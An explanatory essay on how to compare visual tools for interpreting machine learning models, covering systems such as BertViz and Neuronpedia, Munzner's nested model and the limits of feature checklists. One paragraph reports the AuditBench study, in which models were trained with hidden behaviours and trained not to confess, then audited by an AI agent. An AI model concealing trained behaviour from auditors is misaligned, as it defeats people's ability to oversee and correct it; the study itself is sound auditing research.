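# How to compare visual tools for interpreting machine learning models, and what feature checklists leave out

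## What these systems do and what a comparison has to establish

An interpretability visualisation system is interactive software that displays a machine learning model's data, internal workings or outputs so that someone can understand or correct the model. These systems are needed because developers choose the training data and procedure, but the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody can interpret those numbers directly. Much of the software comes from visual analytics, a research field that combines interactive displays with automated analysis to support human reasoning. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys only the systems for neural networks and sorts them by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where.

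Other systems come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from pictures of what an image classifier's filters respond to (2014), through displays of attention in language models (2019), to sparse autoencoders, which by mid-2024 worked on models with billions of parameters.

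### Three systems

The What-If Tool, built at Google (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, *The What-If Tool*, 2019), uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A user supplies a trained model and a sample of data. One panel plots every example as a dot, and the user can arrange and colour the dots by any column of the data or by whether the model's prediction was right. The other panel lists a selected example's values in editable boxes next to the model's score. The user can change a value and run the model again to see the new score.

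Wexler and colleagues demonstrate this with a neural network that uses census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Raising one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 moves the score for "high income" from 0.336 to 0.991 and flips the prediction. Yet the most similar person whom the network classes as a high earner has capital gains of zero. A plot of the score against the whole range of capital gains explains both results, because it shows that the network gives a lower score for a small gain than for either none or a large one. Users hope to learn how predictions depend on inputs like this one, and whether the model performs worse for some groups of people. They sometimes find a bug, as when a researcher at a large technology company noticed that the plot for one input was flat for every example and traced this to an error that had kept the input from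 reaching the deployed model.

The other two systems display internals, and each needs a little background. A language model handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention layers move information between positions in that row, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe, while the remaining layers work within a single position. Each attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. For every token $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, for every token $j$ a key vector $k_j$, and from these the weight

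$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax makes the weights for token $i$ positive and makes them sum to one, and they set how much token $i$ takes from each token $j$. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that $i$ "attends to" $j$.

BertViz, an open-source tool by Jesse Vig, draws these weights. The user enters a sentence, and the main view shows it in two columns, with lines joining the tokens. The colour of a line marks the head, and its thickness marks the weight. BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, has 24 layers of 16 heads, which produce 384 such patterns for every input. A second view therefore shows all the heads as a grid of thumbnails, so the user can scan for informative patterns, and a third shows the individual values in a single head's query and key vectors. *A Multiscale Visualization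 of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) includes a test on GPT-2 with the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". The model's continuation treated "She" as the nurse and "He" as the doctor, and Vig found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" attends more to "doctor". The purpose of such a test is to find the part of the model that produces a behaviour. When BertViz came out, researchers already disagreed about whether attention weights can identify that part.

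Attention weights are part of the model's own computation, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come from a second network that researchers train on the model's activity. They train SAEs because a language model's individual neurons usually have no simple meaning. An SAE represents the activity at one layer using a few active units out of a very large number, and it is trained to reconstruct the original activity approximately from those few. Each unit is an SAE feature and ideally responds to a single concept. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. An SAE can have millions of units, far too many for people to label by hand, so projects such as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* have another language model write the labels.

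Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing the results. Users can pick a model and an SAE, or search the site's 50 million indexed units and vectors. They can search by the meaning of the labels, or enter a text to list the units that respond most strongly to it. Each SAE feature has its own page, which shows the passages that activate it most, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, a machine-written explanation, and a box for trying it on new text, according to *SAE Features* in the site's documentation. Trying new text is important because the strongest examples alone can mislead. A unit whose top passages all concern Star Wars might respond to science fiction in general. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* shows a GPT-2 unit that seems to be about Star Wars, which a user checks with a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine.

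### Users, models and tasks

People use these systems for different purposes. Model developers look for faults to fix. Domain experts, such as doctors or social workers, have to act on a prediction about a particular case. Auditors search for behaviour that a developer overlooked or concealed, and learners want to understand how a kind of model works. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, divide users more coarsely into AI novices, data experts (who include domain experts) and AI experts. They stress that the same goal calls for different designs and measures of success in different groups.

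Wexler and colleagues first intended the What-If Tool for journalists, activists and civil society groups, but then found that people who already have a trained model and a dataset tend to be fairly technical. Neuronpedia began as a game in which the public wrote explanations for parts of a model. It collected over 10,000 explanations before its makers dropped the game in early 2024 to build for researchers. For domain experts, even single words can be a problem. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a tool for child-welfare screeners, who wanted the interface to refer to "risk and protective factors" instead of positive and negative features. The underlying model was a simple kind that machine learning researchers usually call interpretable, but it still confused the screeners whenever an explanation relied on a factor with no clear bearing on risk.

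AI agents are the newest users. An agent mostly receives a tool's output as text or numbers, so colour and layout are lost and almost the only design choice left is what to report. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) evolves interpretability tools intended for agents to read. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained behaviours into 56 models, trained the models not to confess, and measured how often an agent acting as auditor identified the behaviour with different tools.

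Their results show that "which tool is better?" can't be answered without specifying what behaviour the model is hiding and how it learned that behaviour. With only a chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also read summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, its success rate fell to 30.9%. But the summaries raised its successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs on models with a hidden habit of deferring to users, and cut them from 60 to 37 on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare. Tools that read a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from sample conversations. Petri's summaries are not a visual display, but the reversal doesn't depend on that.

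A display that works for one model can also fail for another. When Neuronpedia's developers added a model that OpenAI had trained only on Python code, the usual automatic labeller produced labels like "snippets of code". Strongly negative activity also had its own meaning in this model, which the standard page did not show. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that they had to write a new labeller and page layout. So a comparison needs a named user, model and task before it starts, and a result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

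### Usability, fidelity and utility

Even with all three fixed, "better" can mean several things. Usability is how easily people can operate a system. Fidelity is how accurately a display reflects what the model computes. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) divides fidelity into soundness (what the explanation contains is true of the model) and completeness (it contains enough to work out the output). Utility is how much a system improves the result of its user's work over a baseline, which is whatever the user would otherwise have worked with. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) suggests testing utility by having people do the task with and without the explanation to see whether they do it better or faster with it.

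Suppose a bank's analysts must decide whether a loan model makes more errors for women than for men. They learn to use the What-If Tool in an afternoon. Every score it shows comes from running the actual model, so its fidelity is not in question. But the analysts already have a notebook that prints error rates by sex. They reach the same decision in the same time with the tool, so it has no utility for this task. It might have considerable utility for another task, such as finding out why one applicant was refused.

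*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for checking the work of AI agents that operate a computer. Users had a better experience and needed less time, but their ability to tell correct from incorrect results hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). Their confidence rose most, by 0.85 standard deviations, when they accepted a wrong answer. High fidelity does not guarantee that a method is useful either. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) examined methods that highlight the influential parts of an input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, none of the methods beat the baseline, and differences in fidelity did not explain why.

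Utility without fidelity is also possible, at least in principle. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to catch the model's errors, but everything the highlights implied about its reasoning would be false. An evaluator who measures only one of these properties therefore learns little about the others.

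### Munzner's nested model

A system can fail its users at several stages of its design, and a test that suits one stage can miss a failure at another. Tamara Munzner's 2009 paper *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* explains this by splitting design into four levels, each inside the one before. At the first, outermost level, the designer describes a group's problem in the group's own vocabulary. At the second, abstraction, the designer translates that problem into generic operations (find, compare, sort) on a type of data (a table, a graph). At the third, the designer chooses the visual encoding and the interactions, and at the fourth, an algorithm that produces the picture quickly enough.

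For BertViz, the problem might be finding out why a model links nurses with women. The abstraction is a set of weights between pairs of tokens, in which the user looks for a pattern. The encoding shows the weights as lines of varying thickness, and the algorithm has to compute and draw hundreds of patterns without delay.

| Level | What can go wrong | Evidence before building | Evidence from a working system |
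|---|---|---|---|
| Domain problem | The intended users do not have this problem | Interviews with those users, observation of their work | Rate of adoption |
| Data and task abstraction | The system shows them the wrong thing | None listed | Intended users try it on their own work; field study of everyday use |
| Visual encoding and interaction | The way of showing it does not work | Justification from principles of perception, expert review | Laboratory study of time and errors; analysis of the resulting images |
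| Algorithm | Too slow, too much memory, or incorrect | Analysis of computational complexity | Measured time and memory; inspection of the resulting images |

An error at an outer level passes down to every level inside it. Munzner's example is a group of early tools that drew the network of links between web pages to help people who got lost while browsing. But nobody needs to picture that network to find a page, so even the best drawings only gave users more to think about.

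*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in one of Anthropic's models that attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. A display of tokens and attention weights cannot show why, however well drawn. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". The head under study tends to connect a place with something that does not belong with it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. To see the connection, they had to display which learned units were active at each position, which is a different data abstraction from tokens and weights.

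Munzner thinks abstraction is often the hardest level to get right. It is also the only level for which the scheme lists no check before building, although paper prototypes can give early feedback. Abstraction probably carries more risk for interpretability systems than Munzner had in mind, because an SAE feature is derived data, produced by a trained approximation. If the SAE misrepresents the model, the mistake is at the abstraction level, and improving the page that displays the feature won't fix it.

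Munzner complains that papers often support a claim at one level with evidence from another. Timing the software does not show that people can read the picture, and a laboratory study with tasks set by the experimenters cannot show that anyone outside the laboratory has those tasks. Nor does a poor result in a field study prove that the abstraction is wrong, since the encoding may be poor or the program slow. Informal usability studies help a designer improve a system, but Munzner does not count them as validation. She treats adoption as a weak signal, because good tools often go unused and some poor ones succeed. She admits that the model oversimplifies and that the border between encoding and algorithm is often unclear.

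Meyer, Sedlmair and colleagues argue in *The Nested Blocks and Guidelines Model*, a 2013 extension of Munzner's scheme, that a comparison of two design choices must take into account the assumptions made at the levels above them and the requirements they create at the levels below. BertViz and Neuronpedia already differ at the abstraction level, so measuring which one's users read a value off the screen faster would not show which tool helps more in explaining a model's behaviour. A feature checklist, which marks the functions each system offers, has a similar limitation because it mostly records choices about interaction and leaves the two outer levels unexamined.

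## Making a feature checklist and knowing its limits

You can make a feature checklist from little more than each tool's documentation, so it is usually the first comparison people make. Software engineers have turned it into a method called feature analysis, in which an evaluator scores each tool on a list of functions and weights the scores by importance. Feature analysis is one of nine evaluation methods in DESMET, a methodology for comparing software engineering tools that Barbara Kitchenham and others developed. They wrote detailed guidelines for only three of the nine: formal experiments, quantitative case studies and feature analysis (Kitchenham, Linkman and Law, *DESMET*, 1997).

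*Tool support for systematic reviews in software engineering* (Marshall, 2016) describes nine methods for evaluating tools. Three measure a tool's effect in numbers, through an experiment, a case study or a survey. Four rely on judgement: an evaluator screens the tools against a list of functions, potential users try them on typical tasks, a team uses one on a real project, or existing users answer a survey. The other two are expert estimates of a tool's effect and benchmarking, which runs the tools through a series of tests.

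Kitchenham recommends feature analysis for comparing several tools, and it suits new tools that nobody has measured yet. An organisation that wants to know how a tool affects the quality or speed of its work needs a quantitative method. Even a good feature analysis applies only to its own context. According to Marshall, a DESMET evaluation helps people decide whether a tool suits a particular setting and is not meant to rank tools by effectiveness.

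Long feature checklists take a long time to score and make the results hard to analyse. The evaluator also decides which functions to list, how much each one matters and whether a tool has it, so the final score depends heavily on their opinion.

### Scoring and weighting

Marshall's own feature analysis is more careful than most. It compares four tools for systematic reviews, which search for the published research on a question and combine the findings by a fixed procedure. Marshall evaluated the tools with two supervisors, Kitchenham and Pearl Brereton.

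They first chose the functions, drawing on published accounts of what reviewers find difficult, Marshall's earlier survey of such tools, general criteria for software and their own discussions. The list had 23 entries in four groups: cost and upkeep, set-up, support for the activities of a review (such as selecting studies and extracting data), and management of the process (such as letting several people work on one review). It was based on what reviewers need, which is a better starting point than the tools' menus.

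An evaluator who splits one function into three checklist entries roughly triples its weight in the total score, even without changing the weight given to each entry. Marshall at first had separate entries for reasonable system requirements, an installation guide and a tutorial, which together made up 10 of the 16 points available for set-up. Marshall later merged them into the entry for simple installation because they were too detailed.

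Next, the evaluators defined what would count as having each function. To count as supporting study selection, a tool had to allow selection in several stages, let several people apply the rules independently and help them resolve disagreements. Without such definitions, evaluators can easily credit a tool for what a feature is called rather than what it does. They at first credited one tool, StArt, with quality assessment because it generates a "score" for each paper, but withdrew the credit because the score only counts matching keywords. "Displays SAE features" would need a definition too, since one system might do this for any model the user loads and another only for models that its developers have already processed.

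Each function scored 1 if it was fully present, 0.5 if it was partially supported and 0 if it was absent. Marshall read the documentation and also tried to repeat parts of a finished review with each tool. The developers of SLR-Tool state that it can import collections of papers in several file formats, but the import failed when Marshall tried it, and Marshall had to add papers one at a time. The three evaluators then discussed all 92 scores and changed 13 of them. Marshall admits that the supervisors may have swayed the student in these discussions, and suggests that independent scoring by all three might have been better.

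For the weights, each function $i$ received a multiplier $m_i$: 4 if it was mandatory, 3 if highly desirable, 2 if desirable and 1 if merely nice to have. Each group $g$ received a weight $W_g$, and these weights sum to one. If $s_i$ is a tool's score on function $i$, its overall score is

$$S = \sum_g W_g \, \frac{\sum_{i \in g} m_i s_i}{\sum_{i \in g} m_i}$$

The fraction is the share of available points the tool earned in that group. Marshall's published results are below. SLR-Tool and SLRTOOL are different products.

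| Tool | Cost and upkeep (weight 0.1) | Set-up (0.2) | Review activities (0.4) | Process management (0.3) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLuRp | 100% | 41% | 43% | 100% | 65.4% |
| StArt | 100% | 90% | 37% | 35% | 53.3% |
| SLR-Tool | 75% | 90% | 43% | 35% | 53.2% |
| SLRTOOL | 50% | 72% | 20% | 59% | 45.1% |

Because Marshall prints every score, anyone can check the arithmetic. SLuRp's total includes 2 points for one mandatory function where the rule gives 4, and correcting this raises the tool's score to about 68%. StArt leads SLR-Tool by 0.1 points only because the group percentages were rounded before they were added. Without that rounding, SLR-Tool leads by 0.1. Neither correction changes which tool scores highest, but the second shows that small differences in such a score mean little.

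The weights matter more. SLuRp scores highest because it supports teams well, but it only ties with SLR-Tool on the review activities. Someone reviewing alone might reasonably give set-up a weight of 0.4 and process management 0.1. With those weights, StArt and SLR-Tool score about 65% each and SLuRp about 59%, even after the correction.

The treatment of mandatory functions is a more serious problem. Under Kitchenham's rule, a tool without a mandatory function is unacceptable, whatever else it offers. Marshall classed support for multiple users as mandatory, and both StArt and SLR-Tool scored 0 on it. Yet they rank above SLRTOOL, which has partial support, because in the formula an easy installation can make up for the missing function. Applying the rule strictly would have excluded both tools before the scores were added up.

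Marshall, Brereton and Kitchenham, in *Tools to Support Systematic Reviews in Software Engineering* (2015), asked 13 reviewers from healthcare and the social sciences to rate the importance of each feature in a slightly revised list. The original framework rated free use as highly desirable, but most of the interviewees did not mind paying, and one was wary of trusting valuable data to a free tool. Still, a fuller account of the research, *Tool Features to Support Systematic Reviews in Software Engineering* (2018), found that most importance ratings were very close to the original ones. So the weights are not arbitrary, at least among people who do the same kind of work. Users of interpretability visualisation systems have less in common, and a loan auditor and a researcher who studies attention heads would probably disagree about most of the list.

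### Comparison tables in papers on interpretability tools

Papers that introduce a new tool often include a table of ticks, and few are as careful as Marshall's. *T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) presents a visual system for people who fine-tune language models, or train existing models further for a particular task. The paper's table compares the system with five others in eight columns. T3-Vis has all eight ticks. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), a general system for examining language models, has five, and BertViz has one. No other system in the table has a tick for showing training progress or for pruning, which here means removing attention heads to see what changes.

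The columns largely follow five requirements that Li and colleagues derived from a literature survey and from interviews with five researchers about what they would like to see in such a tool. But Li and colleagues also designed T3-Vis to meet those requirements. Almost any competently built system will fill every column of a table that lists its own design goals, so the full row is evidence that the developers finished what they planned and not much more.

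Another team would have chosen different columns for the table. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020) describes LIT as combining explanations of single predictions, analysis across a dataset, and counterfactual generation, which alters inputs so that the user can see whether the prediction changes. The T3-Vis table has no column for counterfactual generation or for the query and key vectors that BertViz displays. Three of its eight columns cover attention heads (their patterns, importance and removal), while all methods for finding the influential words in an input share one column. Marshall's three entries for set-up have the same effect.

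*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent case. It presents a Python library for explaining language models, and one of the library's two main parts extracts concepts from a model's internal activity in four steps: split the model and record its activity, learn the concepts, label them, and estimate how much each contributes to the output. These steps make up four of the six columns in the paper's first comparison table, and Interpreto is the only tool credited with all six. Neuronpedia gets a cross for learning concepts, which is fair, since people go there to browse SAEs that someone has already trained. But the table has no column for searching millions of labelled units in a browser without writing code, which is the main reason to use Neuronpedia.

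Their second table compares libraries for attribution, which means scoring how much each part of an input influenced the output. The crosses in this table need checking as carefully as the ticks. Inseq, a library for models that generate text, gets a cross under "granularity", which the caption explains as "token, words, sentences". Yet Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, describe a function that merges scores for pieces of words into scores for whole words, and they suggest using it for sentences too. Inseq also gets a cross for simple visualisation, although it can display its scores in a notebook and export them as a web page. That cross may be right under a strict definition, because the caption limits the column to interactive displays of generated text. The granularity cross is harder to explain, unless that column requires a single setting that switches between the levels.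 Gabriele Sarti is an author of both papers, so the crosses probably don't come from unfamiliarity with Inseq. More likely, the column headings are too short to give the full definitions used for scoring.

Ticks also hide differences in quality. In the T3-Vis table, BertViz and T3-Vis both receive a tick for attention, but BertViz joins tokens with lines and T3-Vis colours a grid or the text itself. When Li and colleagues demonstrated T3-Vis to 20 researchers, much of the praise was for how well it shows attention in long documents, compared with displays that use lines. If that is right, the tick hides the most useful difference between the two systems. Some of the researchers also worried about the scatterplot for which T3-Vis receives its tick for embeddings (a model's internal representations of its inputs), because reducing them to two dimensions loses information.

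Interpreto has a tick for labelling concepts, but a tick can't show how useful the labels are. In a demonstration, Poché and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from a small language model using 100 news articles, and had another language model label them. The first ten labels include "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", which would be little help to someone trying to tell these concepts apart. The paper warns that labels can be vague and redundant, and that when nobody can interpret a concept, there is no way to tell whether the cause is a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad label.

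A prose comparison can have the same problem as a table, because its writers still choose which features to compare. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) compare their system with others only in prose. They write that earlier tools cover isolated parts of a model's processing and that none was designed to make the entire prediction process transparent. This in effect compares the tools on a single feature, which they chose themselves. Sarti and colleagues are more generous. They recommend Inseq for repeated quantitative analyses and say that Ecco, a similar library, is better for visualising a model's internals. This is more useful to a reader choosing between the two than a row of ticks would be.

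A partial remedy is for developers to score their tools on someone else's list. The developers of the review tools in *Beyond the Spreadsheet* (2016) used lists from earlier research and acknowledged that their tools did not yet support the whole review process. But a borrowed list may not suit the user either. *Evaluation Framework for Analyzing the Applicability of Criteria Lists* examined published lists for choosing requirements-management software and found that they gave little help to teams working in several locations or to companies developing a family of related products. The best person to choose the rows is therefore someone who knows the user's work and has no stake in any of the tools.

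### Why a higher count can go with a worse tool

Even an impartial, accurate checklist can lead someone to choose the wrong system. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an SAE feature makes a language model associate nurses with women. The analyst searches the SAE features by meaning to find a candidate, checks how it responds to new sentences, then switches it off and reruns the model to see whether the association weakens.

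A checklist of ten functions includes the three that the analyst needs. Tool A has eight of the ten, but it cannot switch an SAE feature off. Tool B has only five, including all three. Tool A scores higher on the checklist, but the analyst who chooses it finds a plausible candidate and then cannot test it without writing code outside the tool.

Weights seem to be the obvious repair. Let each of the three necessary functions count $w$ points and each of the other seven count one. Tool A then has $2w + 6$ points and tool B has $3w + 2$, so A stays ahead as long as

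$$2w + 6 > 3w + 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < 4.$$

With Marshall's multipliers of 4 for a mandatory function and 1 for one that is nice to have, the two tools tie at 14 points out of 19. A larger multiplier for mandatory functions would put B ahead, but a longer list of minor functions would put A ahead again. Adding up points fails when a task needs every step, because extra functions cannot make up for a missing one. The necessary functions must therefore be a pass-or-fail test. To apply it, an evaluator must know what the steps are, which requires analysing the task rather than reading menus.

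Having every function is still not enough, because functions do not always work. A label may be wrong, a search may miss the relevant unit, or the user may misread a plot. Suppose a task has five steps, and users succeed at each of them 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all five is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

A tool can have every function on the checklist that a task needs and still often fail at the task. If the task takes five steps and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, about two attempts in five fail. For the whole task to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

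The 59% figure assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the same attempts fail at every step, perhaps because some users are confused throughout, the whole task can succeed up to 90% of the time. If no two failures occur in the same attempt, it succeeds only half the time. Users can also notice a mistake and go back, which the calculation leaves out. So 59% is only an illustration, and finding the real figure requires measuring complete investigations. A checklist can't be used to tell these cases apart, because a tick shows only that a function exists, not how often it works.

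### Feature fatigue

Extra functions may also do harm. In *Feature Fatigue* (2005), Thompson, Hamilton and Rust found that before using a product, people gave more weight to what it could do and less to how easy it was to operate than they did afterwards. People therefore tended to choose products that were too complex to satisfy them. In one of the studies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, participants were at first more inclined to choose a digital video player with 21 features than one with seven.

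Thompson and colleagues also modeled mathematically how many features a seller should include. In their model, the number that makes a product most attractive when people are choosing is higher than the number that is best for the seller in the long run, and the more a company cares about future sales, the fewer features it should include. Developers of research software may be similarly tempted to add too many features, since people also read feature checklists when choosing a tool.

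The experiments resemble checklist comparison fairly closely, because in both cases people judge capability from a list before they have experienced how hard the product is to use. Expertise does not seem to protect against this. Roland Rust told Entrepreneur, for *Create a Product Your Customers Will Want*, that even the most technically skilled students preferred the simplest devices, which the researchers had not expected.

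In other respects the resemblance is weak. The participants were students using video and music devices, and the outcome measured was their satisfaction. An auditor needs to find out what is wrong with a model, and might still do so with a frustrating tool. Professionals can also spend weeks learning a system, and a function they use once a year may be the reason they need it. Some reviewers interviewed by Marshall and colleagues said that people would put up with a difficult installation if the tool was good enough. But others complained that a reference manager packed too much onto one screen, and about how long the most comprehensive review tool took to learn.

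Sarti and colleagues make a similar complaint about LIT, an interpretability system. They write that its advanced interface gives it a steep learning curve and may be inconvenient for someone with only a few examples to examine. This is weak evidence because they are describing a rival, but LIT came second in the T3-Vis table. The consumer studies probably justify concluding that people who prefer a product based on its feature list may change their minds after using it, and that extra functions should not count in a tool's favour unless the user needs them. The studies do not show that a simpler interpretability visualisation system leads to better findings. Rust advised consumers to try several products before buying (Smith School of Business, 2006). This advice applies here with little change, because many of these systems are free.

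### Checklists as a screening step

Checklists are still useful. A simple screening is quick, so an evaluator can apply it to twenty systems when there is time for a user study of only two. It is also transparent. A reader who disagrees with Marshall's weights can replace them and recalculate in a few minutes, which isn't possible with an expert's overall impression.

Checklists are at their best when they exclude. If a function is necessary, its absence settles the matter, while its presence leaves most questions open. The most useful rows are therefore often the dullest ones, about which models and how much data a system accepts:

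- Tufanov and colleagues tested the LM Transparency Tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters and warn that larger models, which have to run across several machines, might not work. Someone with a model of 400 billion parameters should probably look elsewhere.
- LIT's interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once in 2020, and *The Language Interpretability Tool* states that it is not directly useful for monitoring a model during training.
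- Interpreto works only with text models in the format of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models.
- A user who can reach a model only through a company's online service cannot use any display that needs the model's internal activity, which rules out BertViz and leaves tools such as the What-If Tool that use only inputs and outputs.

Screening can also exclude tools that would work. The LM Transparency Tool comes with support for three families of models, GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2. Tufanov and colleagues explain that users can add many others by putting a name in a settings file, because the tool relies on a separate library that already handles them. For a model outside that library, the user has to write the connecting code. An evaluator who counts only built-in support would reject the tool even for models that are easy to add. A column headed "supports my model" should therefore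 distinguish between models that are built in, models that take a minute to add, and models that take perhaps a few days.

Limits of this kind also go out of date quickly, and developers tend to raise them without revising the paper. An evaluator should take them from the current documentation, note the version and date, and try to load the actual model before excluding a promising system. Systems that pass need a brief trial for the same reason, as the failed import in SLR-Tool shows. The evaluator doesn't need weights or a total at this stage, because each system either meets the necessary conditions or does not. Those that do can go on to a test with the user's own task.

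## Checking which tasks a system supports from start to finish

Once a few systems have passed the screening, an evaluator can compare their task coverage, the share of a user's real tasks that each system supports from start to finish. The result depends heavily on the source of the task list. If the evaluator takes the list from a tool's menus or tutorial, that tool will cover nearly everything, for the same reason that T3-Vis had a tick in every column of its own table.

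### Finding out what users need to do

Tools can shape a list of tasks even when users write it. *Low-Level Components of Analytic Activity in Information Visualization* (Amar, Eagan and Stasko, 2005) draws on 196 questions that students wrote about datasets on cereals, cars, films, mutual funds and grocery shoppers. It sorts them into ten basic tasks: retrieve a value, filter, compute a derived value, find an extreme, sort, determine a range, describe a distribution, find anomalies, cluster and correlate. But the students had seen four commercial tools before they wrote the questions, and they had to use those tools to answer them. A large number asked about correlations, although the instructions had warned against this. Amar and colleagues suspect that the scatterplots in one of the tools led to these questions.

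An evaluator should ask users about their work before showing them the candidate systems. It usually helps to ask about a recent case, including what they had to decide, what they opened first, and how they knew they had finished. Watching people work can reveal steps they forget to mention, such as copying scores into a spreadsheet to sort them. The evaluator should also choose carefully whom to ask. About three quarters of the 52 papers reviewed in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023) described consulting experts about requirements, but many gave no reason for choosing those experts.

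A question bank, which lists typical questions that users ask about a model, can fill gaps in the interviews. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of questions that existing explanation techniques can answer, such as why a model made a prediction and what would have to change for it to make a different one. They added questions about the model's data, output and performance. They then interviewed 20 designers and other product staff at IBM, and asked them to list their users' questions before showing them the bank. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 46 of these (27%) fitted none of the bank's categories. Some of the 46 were specific to one product, but 24 were general enough to add five new forms of question to the bank.

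The interviewees were reporting what their users ask, which is weaker evidence than asking the users, but they also explained why the questions came up. One worked on a supply-chain tool that predicts late deliveries, and said that users want to know the reason for a predicted delay because it determines what they do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. The user's task is to decide whether to call, and an explanation that doesn't help with that decision leaves the task unfinished. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) proposes using the same user questions to choose a technique, design the interface and evaluate it.

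Tasks gathered from interviews are described in the language of one job, which makes systems from different fields hard to compare. *A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks* (Brehmer and Munzner, 2013) addresses this by describing each task in three parts: why someone does it, how they do it, and what goes in and comes out. For example, two tools can help someone show colleagues the path between two points in a large tree diagram. TreeJuxtaposer lets the user rearrange the diagram to keep the path visible, and SpaceTree hides or groups everything else. A feature checklist would list these functions separately, although they serve the same purpose. Recording inputs and outputs also shows whether a user can carry the result of one step into the next, which tools often don't support well.

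### Tasks that someone else can check

Developers often say that a system helps people "explore" or "understand" a model, but an evaluator can't tell from either word when the user has finished. Brehmer and Munzner define "explore" more narrowly, by what the user knows at the start. Users look something up when they know what it is and where it is, locate it when they know only what it is, browse when they know only where to search, and explore when they know neither. For example, an analyst who wants an SAE feature about plants but doesn't know which layer contains one is locating. If they instead want to find anything strange in the model, they are exploring and may need a very different tool.

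Some vague questions can be answered once somebody sets a threshold. For example, one of the students' questions was "What Kellogg's cereals have high fiber?", which requires deciding how many grams count as high. Other questions involve a value judgement, such as which mutual funds are "better", and Amar and colleagues could not fit these into their ten tasks.

A checkable task specifies what the user starts with, what they have to produce, and how another person would judge it. For example, "understand how the model represents plants" could become "starting from the word 'plant', find an SAE feature that responds to vegetation but not to factories." The feature passes if it responds to at least nine of ten new sentences about vegetation and at most one of ten about factories.

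Tasks with answers set in advance reward people for finding what the evaluator already had in mind, but much of the value of a visual display lies in what nobody expected. An evaluator can test open-ended exploration too, by checking the claims it leads users to make. Users could have an hour to write down three claims about the model, which a colleague then tests on new text. A tool that leads people to interesting but false claims would rightly do badly on this test.

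### ConceptViz and its six tasks

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for finding SAE features that match a human concept and checking the match. It uses SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each SAE has 16,384 features, for a total of about 426,000, and Neuronpedia supplies their labels and example texts. Li and colleagues derived the system's tasks from published research and existing tools, including Neuronpedia, without interviewing users. There are six tasks, two in each of three phases.

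To identify an SAE worth examining, the user has to:

1. **Word the query well.** GPT-4o suggests rewordings, and a chart shows how closely the labels match each version. This is meant for ambiguous words such as "interest".
2. **Choose a layer.** The system finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 SAE features whose labels best match the query. It ranks the layers by how many each one contributes to each group, then averages the three ranks.

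To interpret its SAE features, the user has to:

3. **See how they relate to each other.** A map puts SAE features with similar labels close together and highlights those that match the query.
4. **Work out what one of them responds to.** A grid compares how strongly each text activates the SAE feature with how well the text fits its label. A text that scores high on one and low on the other suggests that the label is wrong or incomplete.

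To validate the interpretation, the user has to:

5. **Test it on new text.** The user enters a sentence and sees which tokens activate the SAE feature.
6. **Test its effect on the output.** The system changes the layer's activity $h$ to

$$h' = h + s\,d$$

where $d$ is the direction in which the SAE feature pushes the activity and $s$ is a strength that the user sets. This is called steering. The user compares the text that the model writes at different strengths.

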